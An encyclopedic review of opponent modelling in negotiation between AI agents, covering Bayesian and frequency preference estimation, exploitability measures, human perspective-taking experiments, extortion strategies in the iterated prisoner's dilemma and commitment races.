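# Modelling the other side in negotiation between AI agents: effects on escalation and exploitability

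## What a model of the other side is, and how escalation and exploitability are measured

An opponent model is an agent's estimate of what its counterpart prefers, believes or intends, what it will do next, or how it learns. The term is used in research on games and on automated negotiation, in which programs bargain for people or firms. It applies even when the "opponent" is a trading partner and both sides hope to do well. Bargaining programs date back to the 1980s, and opponent models for them date back to about 1997. Most of the older programs exchanged only offers. Language models now bargain in ordinary sentences, so an agent can base its estimate on what its counterpart writes as well as what it offers.

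A good model of the other side can keep two parties from fighting over something that only one of them values. It can also mislead an agent, because the other side produces most of the evidence behind the model and can fake it. Evidence on whether modelling the other side makes conflict rarer, and whether it makes an agent easier to cheat, comes from game theory, human experiments, learning programs, the board game Diplomacy and simulated crises between language models.

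### Bargaining with hidden preferences

In Deal or No Deal, a bargaining task that Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues gave to pairs of language models in *The Price of Thought*, two players divide a set of items without seeing each other's values. They talk, then each secretly submits a claim, and both score zero if the claims overlap. In the paper's sample round, the items are one book, two hats and two balls. To player A, a ball is worth 4 points, a hat 1 and the book 0. To player B, the book is worth 6 points and every other item 1. A takes both balls and a hat (9 points), and B takes the book and the other hat (7 points). This outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division gives one player more without giving the other less. If they had split the hats and balls evenly and left the book with A, A would have scored 5 and B 2.

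Most bargaining research describes preferences additively. Each issue has a weight, each option within the issue has a score, and the value of a deal is the weighted sum of the scores. Each party also has a reservation value, the worst deal it would accept rather than walk away. Between two parties, a deal is possible only if some outcome meets both reservation values, and there may be very few such outcomes. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-party scenario about building a sports facility, with 720 possible deals. Only 21 satisfy the two parties with a veto and at least three of the others, and only 3 satisfy all six.

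If all the parties published their values, anyone could find those 3 deals by arithmetic. Parties usually keep them private, because a party that reveals its reservation value invites an offer of exactly that much. Opponent modelling is an attempt to infer these hidden values.

### What an agent can estimate, and how

*Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) surveys the field up to 2014 and identifies four things that programs learn about a counterpart: which offers it will accept (determined by its reservation value when haggling over a price), its deadline, its preferences, and the offers it will make next.

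To estimate the other side's beliefs, an agent needs theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to predict behaviour from them. The order of theory of mind is the number of levels in this reasoning. At order 0, an agent models no mind and extrapolates from past behaviour. At order 1, it models the other's mind. At order 2, it models the other's model of the agent's mind, and the recursion can continue to higher orders. Over repeated encounters, an agent may also model how its counterpart learns, so that it can predict how its actions now will change the counterpart's later behaviour.

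Psychologists more often study perspective-taking, which means deliberately considering a situation from the counterpart's point of view. In experiments, researchers usually instruct participants to do this. The instruction may give participants a better opponent model or only make them more sympathetic, and these two results may affect their offers differently.

Among the methods, Bayesian estimation is the most common. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the counterpart, each with a probability, and after every offer it multiplies each probability by how likely that offer would be if the hypothesis were true:

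P(hypothesis | offer) ∝ P(offer | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

Zeng and Sycara's early version, as Baarslag and colleagues describe it, had one hypothesis for each possible reservation price and used the probability-weighted average as its estimate. Hindriks and Tykhonov extended the method to multiple issues, with hypotheses about how the counterpart ranks the issues and scores the options. One difficulty is that the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of issues. Another is that calculating the likelihoods requires an assumption about how the counterpart bargains, usually that it starts high and concedes as time runs out.

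Frequency models are cruder, and *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) gives the classical rule. Whenever the counterpart leaves an issue unchanged from one offer to the next, the agent raises that issue's weight by 1 − t, where t runs from 0 at the start of the talks to 1 at the deadline. Within an issue, an option's estimated value is the number of times it has appeared divided by the count for the most frequent option. If a seller has proposed a two-year warranty six times and a one-year warranty twice, the estimates are 1 and 0.33. The rule needs little computation and can handle huge outcome spaces, which is why it is still used, for example by the competition agent in *ChargingBoul* (2025). But it assumes that the counterpart repeats what it cares about. A seller can raise the estimated weight of a demand it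 doesn't care about by repeating it, and later trade that demand for something it values.

A third approach is to train a predictor on records of earlier negotiations. One of the first neural networks to do this took the counterpart's last five bids and predicted the next. Its design assumed, questionably, that the agent's own offers had no influence on the counterpart. Baarslag and colleagues call predicting a strategy a moving-target problem because the counterpart may change its behaviour in response to the offers that the prediction suggests.

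A fourth way to model the other side is to have a language model infer its preferences in writing. Kuru and colleagues gave eight language models the offers made by one side in simulated talks of at most 20 rounds and asked for that side's full set of weights and scores, with no training for the task. They then measured how well the estimated ranking of all possible deals correlated with the true one, both for the models and for two frequency rules. They conclude that language models generally do better, but the correlations are more mixed. The best language model clearly beat the better frequency rule in two of the five bargaining domains and tied with it in two. In the domain with the sharpest conflict of interest, the classical frequency rule won, at 0.90 against 0.85. Picking the best of eight models also overstates how well the group did. But the models are now more than a year old,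 so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

Konishi and colleagues combine the Bayesian and the written approach. A language model reduces each message to a target and a stance, such as "prefers issue 1". A formula then assigns that statement a higher likelihood under hypotheses that put more weight on issue 1. The agent multiplies this likelihood by that of the accompanying offer. The formula treats what the parties write as broadly truthful, which a bluffer can exploit. Konishi and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and suggest a reliability term as future work.

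### A division of 10

The following example shows the two effects of believing a counterpart. A proposes how to split 10 with B, and gets nothing if B refuses. Before the proposal, B claims to have a reservation value of 6. The claim is true with probability q; otherwise B's reservation value is 2. B accepts any offer at or above its true value.

If A believes the claim and offers 6, B accepts whether or not the claim is true, and A keeps 4. If A ignores the claim and offers an even 5, B accepts if it needs only 2 but refuses if it really needs 6. A then averages 5(1 − q), where q is the probability that B really needs 6. This is less than 4 when q is above 0.2, so A can do better by acting on the claim even when it is probably false.

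An even split is a weak alternative, though. Any B that would accept 5 would also accept 2, so an A that disregards the claim should offer 2, for an average of 8(1 − q). Believing the claim does better than that only when q is above 0.5. Much of the argument over whether agents are too credulous depends on whether a critic is comparing belief with an even split or with an offer of 2.

The table gives A's payoff under each policy for three kinds of counterpart.

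| A's policy | B needs 2 and admits it | B needs 6 and says so | B needs 2 but claims 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer whatever B claims to need | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Offer 5 regardless | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Offer 2 regardless | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Only the believing policy avoids a breakdown with the honest B in the middle column. With the bluffer, it leaves A with 4, whereas an offer of 2 would have left A with 8.

The value of q also changes with how many counterparts bluff. Suppose three in ten counterparts really need 6. If a quarter of the rest bluff, a claim of 6 is true about 63% of the time, and believing it earns 4, while offering 2 earns about 2.9 on average. If all of the rest bluff, the claim is true 30% of the time, and offering 2 is better, earning 5.6 on average against 4. An agent does better by believing claims while bluffing is rare, but its belief gives counterparts a reason to bluff. An experiment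 that tests an agent only on honest counterparts will therefore make opponent modelling look safer than it is.

### Exploitability and its neighbours

Exploitability is how much an agent loses when its counterpart knows its way of playing and adapts to profit from it. As a formula, with π for A's policy:

exploitability of π = A's payoff with π against a reference counterpart − A's payoff with π against a counterpart that best responds to π

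The reference case is a B that needs 2 and admits it. B's best response to the believing policy is to claim that it needs 6, which lowers A's payoff from 8 to 4, so the policy's exploitability is 4. (If B could name any figure, it would claim nearly 10, and the loss would approach 8.) Both fixed offers have an exploitability of zero because they don't depend on what B says. However, they reach no deal with any counterpart that needs 6, so a policy that can't be exploited may still bargain badly.

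The reference counterpart should have the same needs as the best responder. Otherwise, the subtraction will mix the effect of cheating with the effect of facing a party that has less to give. The difference can be negative, because a counterpart that knows exactly when A will walk away may settle before that point and leave both better off.

That last possibility doesn't arise in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss and where the formal concept of exploitability was developed. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure how far a policy's result against its worst-case opponent falls below the value that perfect play guarantees. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages what each player could gain by switching to a best response. This average is zero exactly when the players are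 at a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. In bargaining the total is not fixed, so B's gain is a poor proxy for A's loss, which has to be measured directly.

Finding the best response is the hard part. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points, far too many to search, so Timbers and colleagues freeze the agent and train a second program to beat it. Their results also show that ordinary matches are a poor guide to exploitability. In Leduc poker, a miniature game used for research, a near-equilibrium program won 0.72 a game from an agent trained by standard reinforcement learning. A program trained to beat that agent won 4.46, summed over the two seats, out of a theoretical maximum of 4.78. The maximum against an agent that plays at random is 4.74, so the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a random one.

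The amount a trained exploiter wins is a lower bound on what a perfect one could win. With language models the gap may be wide, because nobody can list every message an exploiter could send to a bargaining agent. If an experimenter tries a few tricks and they fail, the result shows only that the agent resisted those tricks.

An agent can end up with too little for reasons other than exploitation:

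- Accommodation is moving an offer towards what the counterpart wants without getting anything in return. An A that knows B needs only 2, and offers 5 because B would like more, has accommodated. It loses 3 even if B never set out to get them.
- Anchoring is the pull of the first number or proposal on the final agreement. An A that disbelieves the claim of 6 and still comes up to 5, where 2 would do, may have been anchored.
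- Ordinary poor bargaining covers the rest, for instance an A that offers 5 to everybody out of habit.

Exploitability, accommodation, anchoring and poor bargaining can all produce the same 3-point loss on a single payoff sheet. The experimenter can tell them apart by changing the conditions of the negotiation. If A is exploitable, its loss grows once the counterpart learns its policy. To test for accommodation, the experimenter tells A what B wants and checks whether A's offers move towards B without a concession in return. To test for anchoring, the experimenter changes only the opening number and checks whether the loss changes. A loss that persists through all of these changes is probably just poor bargaining.

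Opponent modelling can also make an agent less exploitable. A fixed strategy becomes predictable over a long enough history, so Baarslag and colleagues recommend modelling the counterpart and adapting to it, which makes the agent's own strategy harder to learn. They also describe how an agent can exploit its counterpart by estimating the counterpart's deadline, checking that its own is later, and stalling until the counterpart concedes.

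### Measuring escalation and breakdown

Escalation is a move to more hostile or damaging action. It differs from breakdown, which is the failure to reach a deal. Talks between two firms can break down politely because no price suits both, and two governments can escalate through a month of threats and still sign a treaty. Experiments measure escalation in several ways, none of them complete.

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
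|---|---|---|
| Threats | Hostile wording in messages | Whether anyone carries them out; hostile acts without a warning |
| Retaliation | A harmful move in answer to a harmful move | Who began it; whether it deterred worse |
| Conflicting claims | Both sides demanding the same thing | Whether the clash was deliberate or a misunderstanding |
| Steps up a ladder of force | The level of action, from protest to all-out attack | The size of each step, which the designer chooses |
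| Agreement rate | The share of talks that end in a deal | The terms of the deal, and any hostility on the way to it |
| Time to agreement | Rounds or minutes used | Whether one side simply gave in |
| Joint payoff | The sum of both sides' results | How the sum divides between them |

Many papers on automated negotiation report an agreement rate, which can mislead in both directions. In the experiments by Konishi and colleagues, agents with no explicit opponent model proposed a workable deal at some point in 97% of runs, but the final proposal was acceptable to enough parties in only 76%. The difference arose because the leading party chose the wrong final package, which shows that negotiations can fail without threats.

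*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) measures how well agreements work once they are carried out. Six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and trade shares, the software carries out valid agreements within limits on production capacity, and an index of economic health gives the score. An agent prompted to reason step by step reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1 out of 100, compared with 68.8 for the paper's own agent. Some deals were too vague to execute, and others were valid but delivered little. Kong and colleagues conclude that agreement rate is a poor proxy for value. However, their five agents rank in the same order on both measures, so in this experiment agreement rate gave the same ranking but obscured the size of the differences.

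### Why the comparison needs an agent without the model

An agent with an opponent model may bargain well because of the model or because the rest of the agent is well designed. Attributing the result to the model requires comparing the agent with an otherwise identical version that has a weaker model or none. Baarslag and colleagues note that the most common test does this by measuring an agent's average payoff with and without the model across a range of opponents and domains. They advise also reporting how accurate the model's estimates are.

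In the sports-facility experiment, all six parties agreed in 37% of 500 runs when they used no explicit model. Full agreement rose to 62% when every party used the combined Bayesian method and to 56% with a Bayesian model of offers alone. It fell to 32% when every party had a language model guess the others' scores directly. Poor accuracy does not explain the drop, because the offers-only method produced more deals than direct guessing despite being less accurate. The leading party's average squared error was 189 with the offers-only method and 163 with direct guessing. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their own method helped because it was similarly accurate across the parties, but the offers-only method had the most uneven errors of the three and still led to more full agreements than direct guessing. How an agent uses an estimate seems to matter at least as much as how accurate the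 estimate is.

Strictly speaking, even the 37% condition involved some modelling. Those agents were instances of GPT-4.1 reading one another's messages, and a language model may infer a good deal about its counterpart without being told to. With such agents, the comparison is nearly always between more modelling and less.

Other designs change too much at once. Hakimov and colleagues switched the reasoning mode of several language models on and off, and GPT-5's score in the English version of Deal or No Deal rose from 32.3 without reasoning to 87.9 with it. Reasoning may have improved its picture of the other player, but it could equally have improved its arithmetic or its compliance with the game's rules, which also affects the score. Kong and colleagues isolate the effect better by adding one component at a time. When they added a profile of each counterpart's trustworthiness, predictability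 and readiness to concede to an agent that already had a memory, the economic index rose from 55.3 to 59.0. They note that the gain might have been different if they had added the components in another order.

Measuring exploitability also requires varying the counterpart. The experimenter has to run the agent with and without a model of the other side, and test each version against both a straightforward counterpart and one that adapts to take advantage of it. Konishi and colleagues assumed that all messages were sincere, so the rise they found from 37% to 62% is evidence about breakdown between sincere parties. They did not test how much a dishonest counterpart could have extracted from the same agents.

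## People told to take the other side's perspective

The instruction to consider the counterpart's point of view comes from experiments on people, mostly students playing roles, and researchers now also give it to language models. It has helped negotiators find deals they would otherwise have missed. It has also made people greedier when taking from a shared supply, and less honest when they had a rival in mind.

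### A deal hidden behind the price

*Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known evidence in favour, from three studies of MBA students. In the first two, pairs negotiated the sale of a petrol station. Price alone could not settle the sale, because the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum. But the seller wanted the money for a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. The pairs could reach a deal if they discovered that a lower price plus a promise of work suited both.

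In the first study, the researchers gave no instructions about perspective. Of 35 pairs, 24 found a deal of this kind, and a questionnaire a week later measured how far each student habitually took other people's perspectives. Pairs with higher scores were more likely to have found such a deal, though the result only just reached significance (p = 0.050), and students who had done well may have rated themselves more generously. When the researchers looked at each role separately, only the buyer's score was related to success, so in the second study, with 76 new pairs, they gave instructions only to buyers.

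One group of buyers was told to concentrate on its own role. A second was told to imagine what the station owner was feeling, which was meant to prompt empathy, an emotional response to another person's situation. A third was told to work out what the owner was thinking and what "their interests and purposes" were in selling, which was meant to prompt perspective-taking in the narrower, intellectual sense. Pairs reached a deal in 9 of 23 cases in the self-focused group, 15 of 28 in the empathy group and 19 of 25 in the perspective-taking group.

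In the third study, 73 pairs negotiated a job offer with eight issues, and only the recruiters received an instruction. The two sides had different priorities on some issues. A bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, and the values were reversed for holiday. If each side gave way on the issue worth less to it, both scored 4,000 across the two, compared with roughly 2,800 if they met halfway on both.

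| Instruction to buyer or recruiter | Station deals | Station seller's satisfaction (1 to 7) | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on own role | 39% | 5.0 | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 |
| Empathy | 54% | 6.3 | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 |
| Perspective-taking | 76% | 5.7 | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 |

Empathy, unlike perspective-taking, seems to have reduced negotiators' own gains. Empathic recruiters scored 423 points lower than self-focused ones, while the candidates facing them scored 1,173 points higher than those facing self-focused recruiters. Empathic recruiters got 43% of the joint total, compared with 50% for self-focused recruiters and 51% for perspective-takers. This looks like accommodation, but the recruiters' loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.145), and neither was the gap in deal rates between empathy and perspective-taking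 in the station sale (p = 0.089). The candidates' gain was significant (p = 0.02).

Galinsky and colleagues report that recruiters who took the candidate's perspective did significantly better for themselves, but their test holds the candidate's score constant, so a higher score for the recruiter means a higher joint total. The test is therefore better evidence that perspective-takers enlarged the total than that they captured a larger share of it, and a 51% share is hardly different from 50%.

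The perspective-taking instruction may have given buyers a hint rather than improved their model of the seller. The solution to the station puzzle depends on the seller's purposes, and the instruction told buyers to think about purposes. The empathy instruction pointed to the solution less directly.

Galinsky and colleagues measured deals, points and satisfaction, not escalation, although their paper opens with the Cuban missile crisis and ends by calling its peaceful outcome a predictable result of good perspective-taking. They suggest that empathy might calm angry disputants, but they did not test this. They did not test exploitability either, because no candidate knew that the recruiter was empathic and adjusted to profit from it. They do speculate that the best individual result would go to somebody who takes the perspective of an opponent who already feels empathy for them, which comes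 close to describing exploitation.

### Fewer deadlocks without better guesses

Trötschel, Hüffmeier and colleagues (2011) tested the idea on a different task in *Perspective Taking as a Means to Overcome Motivational Barriers in Negotiations*. They had 80 pairs of students play a divorcing couple with 15 minutes to divide nine household items. If the two couldn't agree on an item, neither got points for it. In half the pairs, students could improve their chance of a cash prize by raising their individual score, and in the other half by raising the joint score. Within each half, some pairs were told to consider the other party's intentions and interests, and the rest were told to concentrate on their own.

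Selfish pairs told to concentrate on their own interests deadlocked on items far more often than selfish pairs told to take the other side's perspective. Those focused on their own interests averaged 48.8 points a person, while the perspective-takers averaged 56. The maximum was 57 each if both did equally well. Cooperative pairs averaged 56 under either instruction, so perspective-taking helped selfish pairs but made almost no difference to cooperative ones.

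Afterwards, each participant ranked how much the other cared about money, leisure and mementoes. Errors could range from 0 to 4. Perspective-takers averaged about 2.7 and the self-focused group about 3.1, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). Ranking three things at random gives an average error of 2.67, so the perspective-takers did no better than chance. Because the two roles had opposite priorities, participants who assumed that the other shared their own would have scored 4. The larger errors in the self-focused group suggest that some did assume this.

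Whatever reduced the deadlocks in this study, then, it was probably not an accurate opponent model. People told to consider the other party may simply have been readier to give way. The comparison group may also account for part of the difference, because its instruction warned participants against "getting distracted" by the other party's perspective. With no neutral group, the experiment can't separate help from one instruction and harm from the other. (The self-focused buyers and recruiters in the 2008 studies raise a milder version of the same problem.)

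Trötschel and colleagues attribute the weak guesses to a task with too little to trade, so they included more tradeable issues in two further studies. In one, the drop in deadlocks among selfish pairs was explained by negotiators conceding on issues less important to them in return for concessions on more important ones. In the other, the benefit disappeared when the negotiation was zero-sum. This makes sense because learning what the other side wants helps only if there is something to swap. For example, a buyer who has jobs to offer can use the knowledge that a seller needs one, but in a zero-sum negotiation any point one side gains is lost by the other. All three studies counted deadlocked items, which are a form of breakdown.

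### Resisting the first offer

Thinking about the other side can protect a negotiator from anchoring, even when price is the only issue. A high opening figure is usually thought to draw attention to whatever would justify it, as Adam Galinsky, an author of the 2008 paper, explains in HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*. Estate agents who saw a high list price thought more about a house's spacious rooms and less about its small yard.

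In three experiments in *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001), the side that made the first offer got the better price, whether it was the buyer or the seller. The advantage disappeared when the other side thought about the opponent's reservation price or alternatives to a deal. Suppose a seller opens at 100. A buyer who estimates that the seller could get 60 elsewhere has a second number to bargain from. The estimate need not be especially accurate, since on this account any information that contradicts the opening offer, perhaps including the buyer's own target price, should weaken the offer's influence.

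The experiments measured how the two sides divided the price, so the result concerns anchoring. It is somewhat relevant to exploitability, since an opponent who knows that an agent follows first offers can open high. But the experiments did not test the remedy against an opponent who knew about it and could, for example, lie about their own alternatives.

The advantage of making the first offer has since held up in a large preregistered meta-analysis, *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* by Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, including Galinsky (2025). Across 90 studies, negotiators who moved first did better by 0.42 standard deviations on average. The effect varied a good deal with the setting, and a new study's result would probably fall between −0.32 and 1.16, so moving first can backfire. The meta-analysis confirms the problem that Galinsky and Mussweiler described, but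 it covers only who opens and how ambitiously, not whether perspective-taking solves that problem.

Ambitious opening offers also led to more failed talks, though this estimate rests on only seven studies. In two further experiments with a total of 2,121 people, Petrowsky and colleagues traced the failures to the recipient's anger. This is the clearest link between a tactic and hostile feeling among the bargaining studies here, although the outcome the researchers counted was still failure to reach a deal.

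They also describe how a negotiator can use a good reading of the other side to exploit them. An opening offer may reveal that both parties want the same thing on some issue, as when a recruiter and a candidate both prefer San Francisco. A candidate who notices this can pretend to want another city, then "concede" San Francisco in return for more salary.

### Expecting the other side to grab

Perspective-taking had a worse effect when people could take from a shared supply. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, asked participants how a group should share a scarce resource. According to a summary by Harvard's Program on Negotiation, *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, half considered only how much they could fairly take themselves. The rest first considered what would be fair for the others, then wrote down a fair amount for each party.

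Thinking about the others led people to name a smaller share as fair for themselves, but they then took more. Epley and colleagues call this reactive egoism, meaning selfish behaviour in response to the selfishness people expect from others. The same three researchers explain why this happens in a 2006 chapter, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*. Imagining other people's viewpoints brings to mind cynical theories about what they will do, particularly in competition, and people act on those theories.

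Considering the other side's perspective can backfire even when nobody starts out greedy. In an invented example, four fishing crews share a stock that can bear a catch of 100 tonnes. One crew, thinking only of itself, decides that 30 tonnes would be fair because it has the biggest boat. After considering the other three, it accepts that 25 is fairer. But thinking about what the others will do also leads it to expect each of them to take 35. It takes 35 too, because if it held back, the stock would still be overfished and it would have the smallest catch. If all four crews reason this way, each takes the 35 tonnes that the others expected, and the total catch is 140 tonnes.

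The station buyer would have gained nothing by grabbing, because the seller could refuse. By considering what the seller wanted, the buyer could find something to offer. The crews, by contrast, need nobody's consent and have only fish to divide, so a crew that considers what the others want learns only how hard they will compete.

Of the measures in these experiments, taking from a shared stock is the closest to making conflicting claims, which can be a form of escalation. But participants acted on what they imagined the others would do, so taking more was not a hostile reply to anything the others had done. The others also had no round in which to respond, so it is impossible to tell whether reactive egoism would have set off a spiral of escalation.

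A more accurate view of others can also cause resentment. In four experiments on group work, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) asked members to consider what their colleagues had contributed. Those who had done much of the work themselves were less satisfied and less keen to collaborate again. The researchers argue that considering other people's contributions can show how little those people have done.

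### Rivals and dishonesty

Pierce, Kilduff, Galinsky and Sivanathan tested in 2013 whether the effect of perspective-taking depends on the relationship between the parties. In an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *The Dark Side of Empathy*, 70 MBA students recalled someone they had competed or cooperated with, then imagined negotiating with that person. Some thought about how they would approach the talks, and others about the tactics the other person would use. Among students who recalled a competitor, those who thought about the other person's tactics were more willing to use ethically questionable tactics themselves. Among students who recalled a cooperative partner, perspective-taking made no difference.

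A second experiment, with 233 MBA students, measured actual dishonesty. After similar exercises, the students had four minutes to solve four anagrams and then reported how many they had solved. Two of the anagrams had no solution, so anyone who claimed more than two was lying. Perspective-takers exaggerated more if they had recalled a competitor than if they had recalled a partner. The competitor had no part in the anagram task, so these lies can't have been a defence against anything the competitor might do. Suspicion of one person seems to have loosened the students' standards in general.

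These measures cover willingness to deceive and cheating but not threats or retaliation, so they show a possible step towards escalation rather than escalation itself. Pierce and colleagues also told participants to imagine the other person's tactics, whereas the buyers in the station sale were told to think about the owner's interests. Listing a rival's likely tricks may itself prepare a person for a fight. An experiment could measure how much of the harm comes from rivalry and how much from thinking about tactics only if it varied both, with some people considering a rival's interests and others a partner's tactics.

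Gilin, Maddux, Carpenter and Galinsky, also in 2013, studied something closer to escalation, using a war game in which players chose in each round whether to disarm or attack. People who scored higher on a perspective-taking questionnaire did well in the game. The Glass Hammer article *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart* quotes the researchers' conclusion that perspective-taking is the more effective skill when success depends on understanding an opponent's strategic intent. But a player who correctly predicts that the other side will disarm can use that knowledge either to make peace or to attack at the best moment, and doing well in the game doesn't show which the player did.

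## Extortion and agents that model how the other side learns

When the same two parties meet repeatedly, each can learn from how the other behaves. An agent that can predict how its counterpart will adapt may be able to lead it into cooperation, or into accepting a bad share. Researchers have mostly studied this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but over many rounds a player can make its cooperation depend on what the other has done. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

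### An unfair share that the other side has reason to accept

Tit-for-tat treats both sides equally. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that equally simple strategies can enforce an unequal result. Their extortioner, X, looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a fixed probability after each of the four possible outcomes. With the right probabilities, the long-run scores obey this rule whatever the other player, Y, does:

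X's score − 1 = χ × (Y's score − 1)

The 1 is each player's payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. When χ is 3, X gains three points above that payoff for every point Y gains above it. Several sets of probabilities enforce this factor, and Press and Dyson give the following one.

| Previous round | Probability that X cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 1/2 (50%) |
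| X defected, Y cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose Y gives in and cooperates in every round. Only the first and third rows then matter, and the share of rounds in which X cooperates, c, must satisfy

c = (11/13) × c + (7/26) × (1 − c)

which gives c = 7/11. X scores 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Y scores 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each.

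Y scores less by resisting than by giving in. If Y always defects, X soon stops cooperating for good and both average 1. If Y cooperates at random half the time, the same calculation gives Y 1.52 and X 2.56. Y always does better by cooperating more, and X always gains three times as much as Y does. A longer memory doesn't help Y either. Press and Dyson prove that, from X's side, any strategy based on a longer history is equivalent to one based on the history that both players remember. As X raises the factor, Y's best score falls towards 1 and Y loses its reason to cooperate, which limits how much X can demand.

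Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of Y. The first, an "evolutionary" player, adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering X's strategy or score. Machine-learning researchers call a similar agent a naive learner because it improves its own payoff while treating its counterpart as a fixed part of the environment. In one simulation, an evolutionary Y faced an extortion factor of 5 and changed its strategy in small steps. In all ten runs shown, X ended up with the maximum score of 3.94 and Y with 1.59. Press and Dyson have no proof that this always happens, but they found no exception in a much larger number of runs.

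The other kind of Y has a theory of mind, meaning here that Y knows X has a strategy and could change it. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both worse off. Y can refuse by defecting, which hurts both players, in the hope that X will lower its extortion factor. This works only if X is watching how Y plays. If X has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing gains Y nothing.

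### Populations and people that refuse

Two extortioners do badly against each other. If each enforces a factor of 3 on the other, the only solution is a score of 1 for both. In a 2012 commentary quoted in *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023), Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin wrote that two players with a theory of mind will each try to extort the other at first, and both will earn little.

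This is also why extortion fails in evolving populations, where individuals copy strategies that earn more. An extortioner beats each opponent it meets, but as extortion spreads, extortioners increasingly meet one another. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that began with extortion and found that they evolved towards generous strategies. Extortion succeeded only in very small populations. Generous strategies also tie the two players' scores together, but they use the payoff for mutual cooperation as the baseline. Whenever the pair falls short of that payoff, the generous player bears more of the loss than its opponent. By Stewart and Plotkin's condition, a generous strategy in a population of 100 can resist replacement only if it bears no more than about twice its opponent's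 loss.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) considers extortioners that can recognise their own kind and so avoid harming each other. It concludes that this advantage would be short-lived, because opposing strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition.

People resist extortion for a different reason. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what kind of opponent they faced. Half played an extortionate program and half a generous one. The two kinds of program rewarded cooperation about equally, yet students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 67.7% with the generous ones. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents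 but earned less than the generous programs, about €0.19 to €0.21 a round compared with about €0.24.

In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated at all. Against the strongly extortionate program, cooperating 10% less often cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues regard this as costly punishment. It is also a mild form of retaliation, which is one of the measures of escalation. It is less clear whether the students were trying to change their opponent's behavior. More than half said that equality had influenced their decisions, and a person can refuse an unfair share without expecting the refusal to change anything.

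*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* suggests that people's beliefs about their opponent affect how well extortion works. In this experiment, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated at similar rates with both programs. This fits Press and Dyson's account, since a person has little reason to punish a program that won't change. But the result also required a long game, so learning time explains some of it.

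Refusal can also fail against an opponent that is able to change its behaviour. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, partners tried to discipline extortioners at a cost to themselves, but the extortioners did not give in when they could earn a bonus for winning.

### The race to commit first

If a player that won't adjust can extort one that does, every player has a reason to refuse to adjust. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo developed this argument in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). It is easiest to see in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. In one version, both score 0 if both swerve and −100 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver scores −1 and the other scores 1.

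Suppose B is known to predict A's move accurately and then do whatever is best in reply. A does best to commit to going straight, since B will foresee this and swerve. B loses because A can rely on it to act on its accurate prediction. B's obvious remedy is to commit to going straight before working out what A will do. Both drivers now want to commit as early as possible, perhaps before they have thought much about the situation, and if both do so they crash. This can happen even if neither sees the other's commitment, as long as each expects the other to predict its move.

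The main answer is that an agent can predict its counterpart well without giving in to it. In a reply to Kokotajlo's post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that commitment races arise only between agents that yield to anyone who looks committed. In his example, two agents are dividing $10, and one demands $6 when $5 would be fair. The other accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demander earns slightly less than $5 on average, no matter how early it commits.

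The same policy works against Press and Dyson's extortioner, X. If its opponent, Y, yields for the whole game with probability p and otherwise always defects, X averages 1 + 2.73p. When p is below 0.73, that is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so an X that can foresee this policy does better by offering fair terms.

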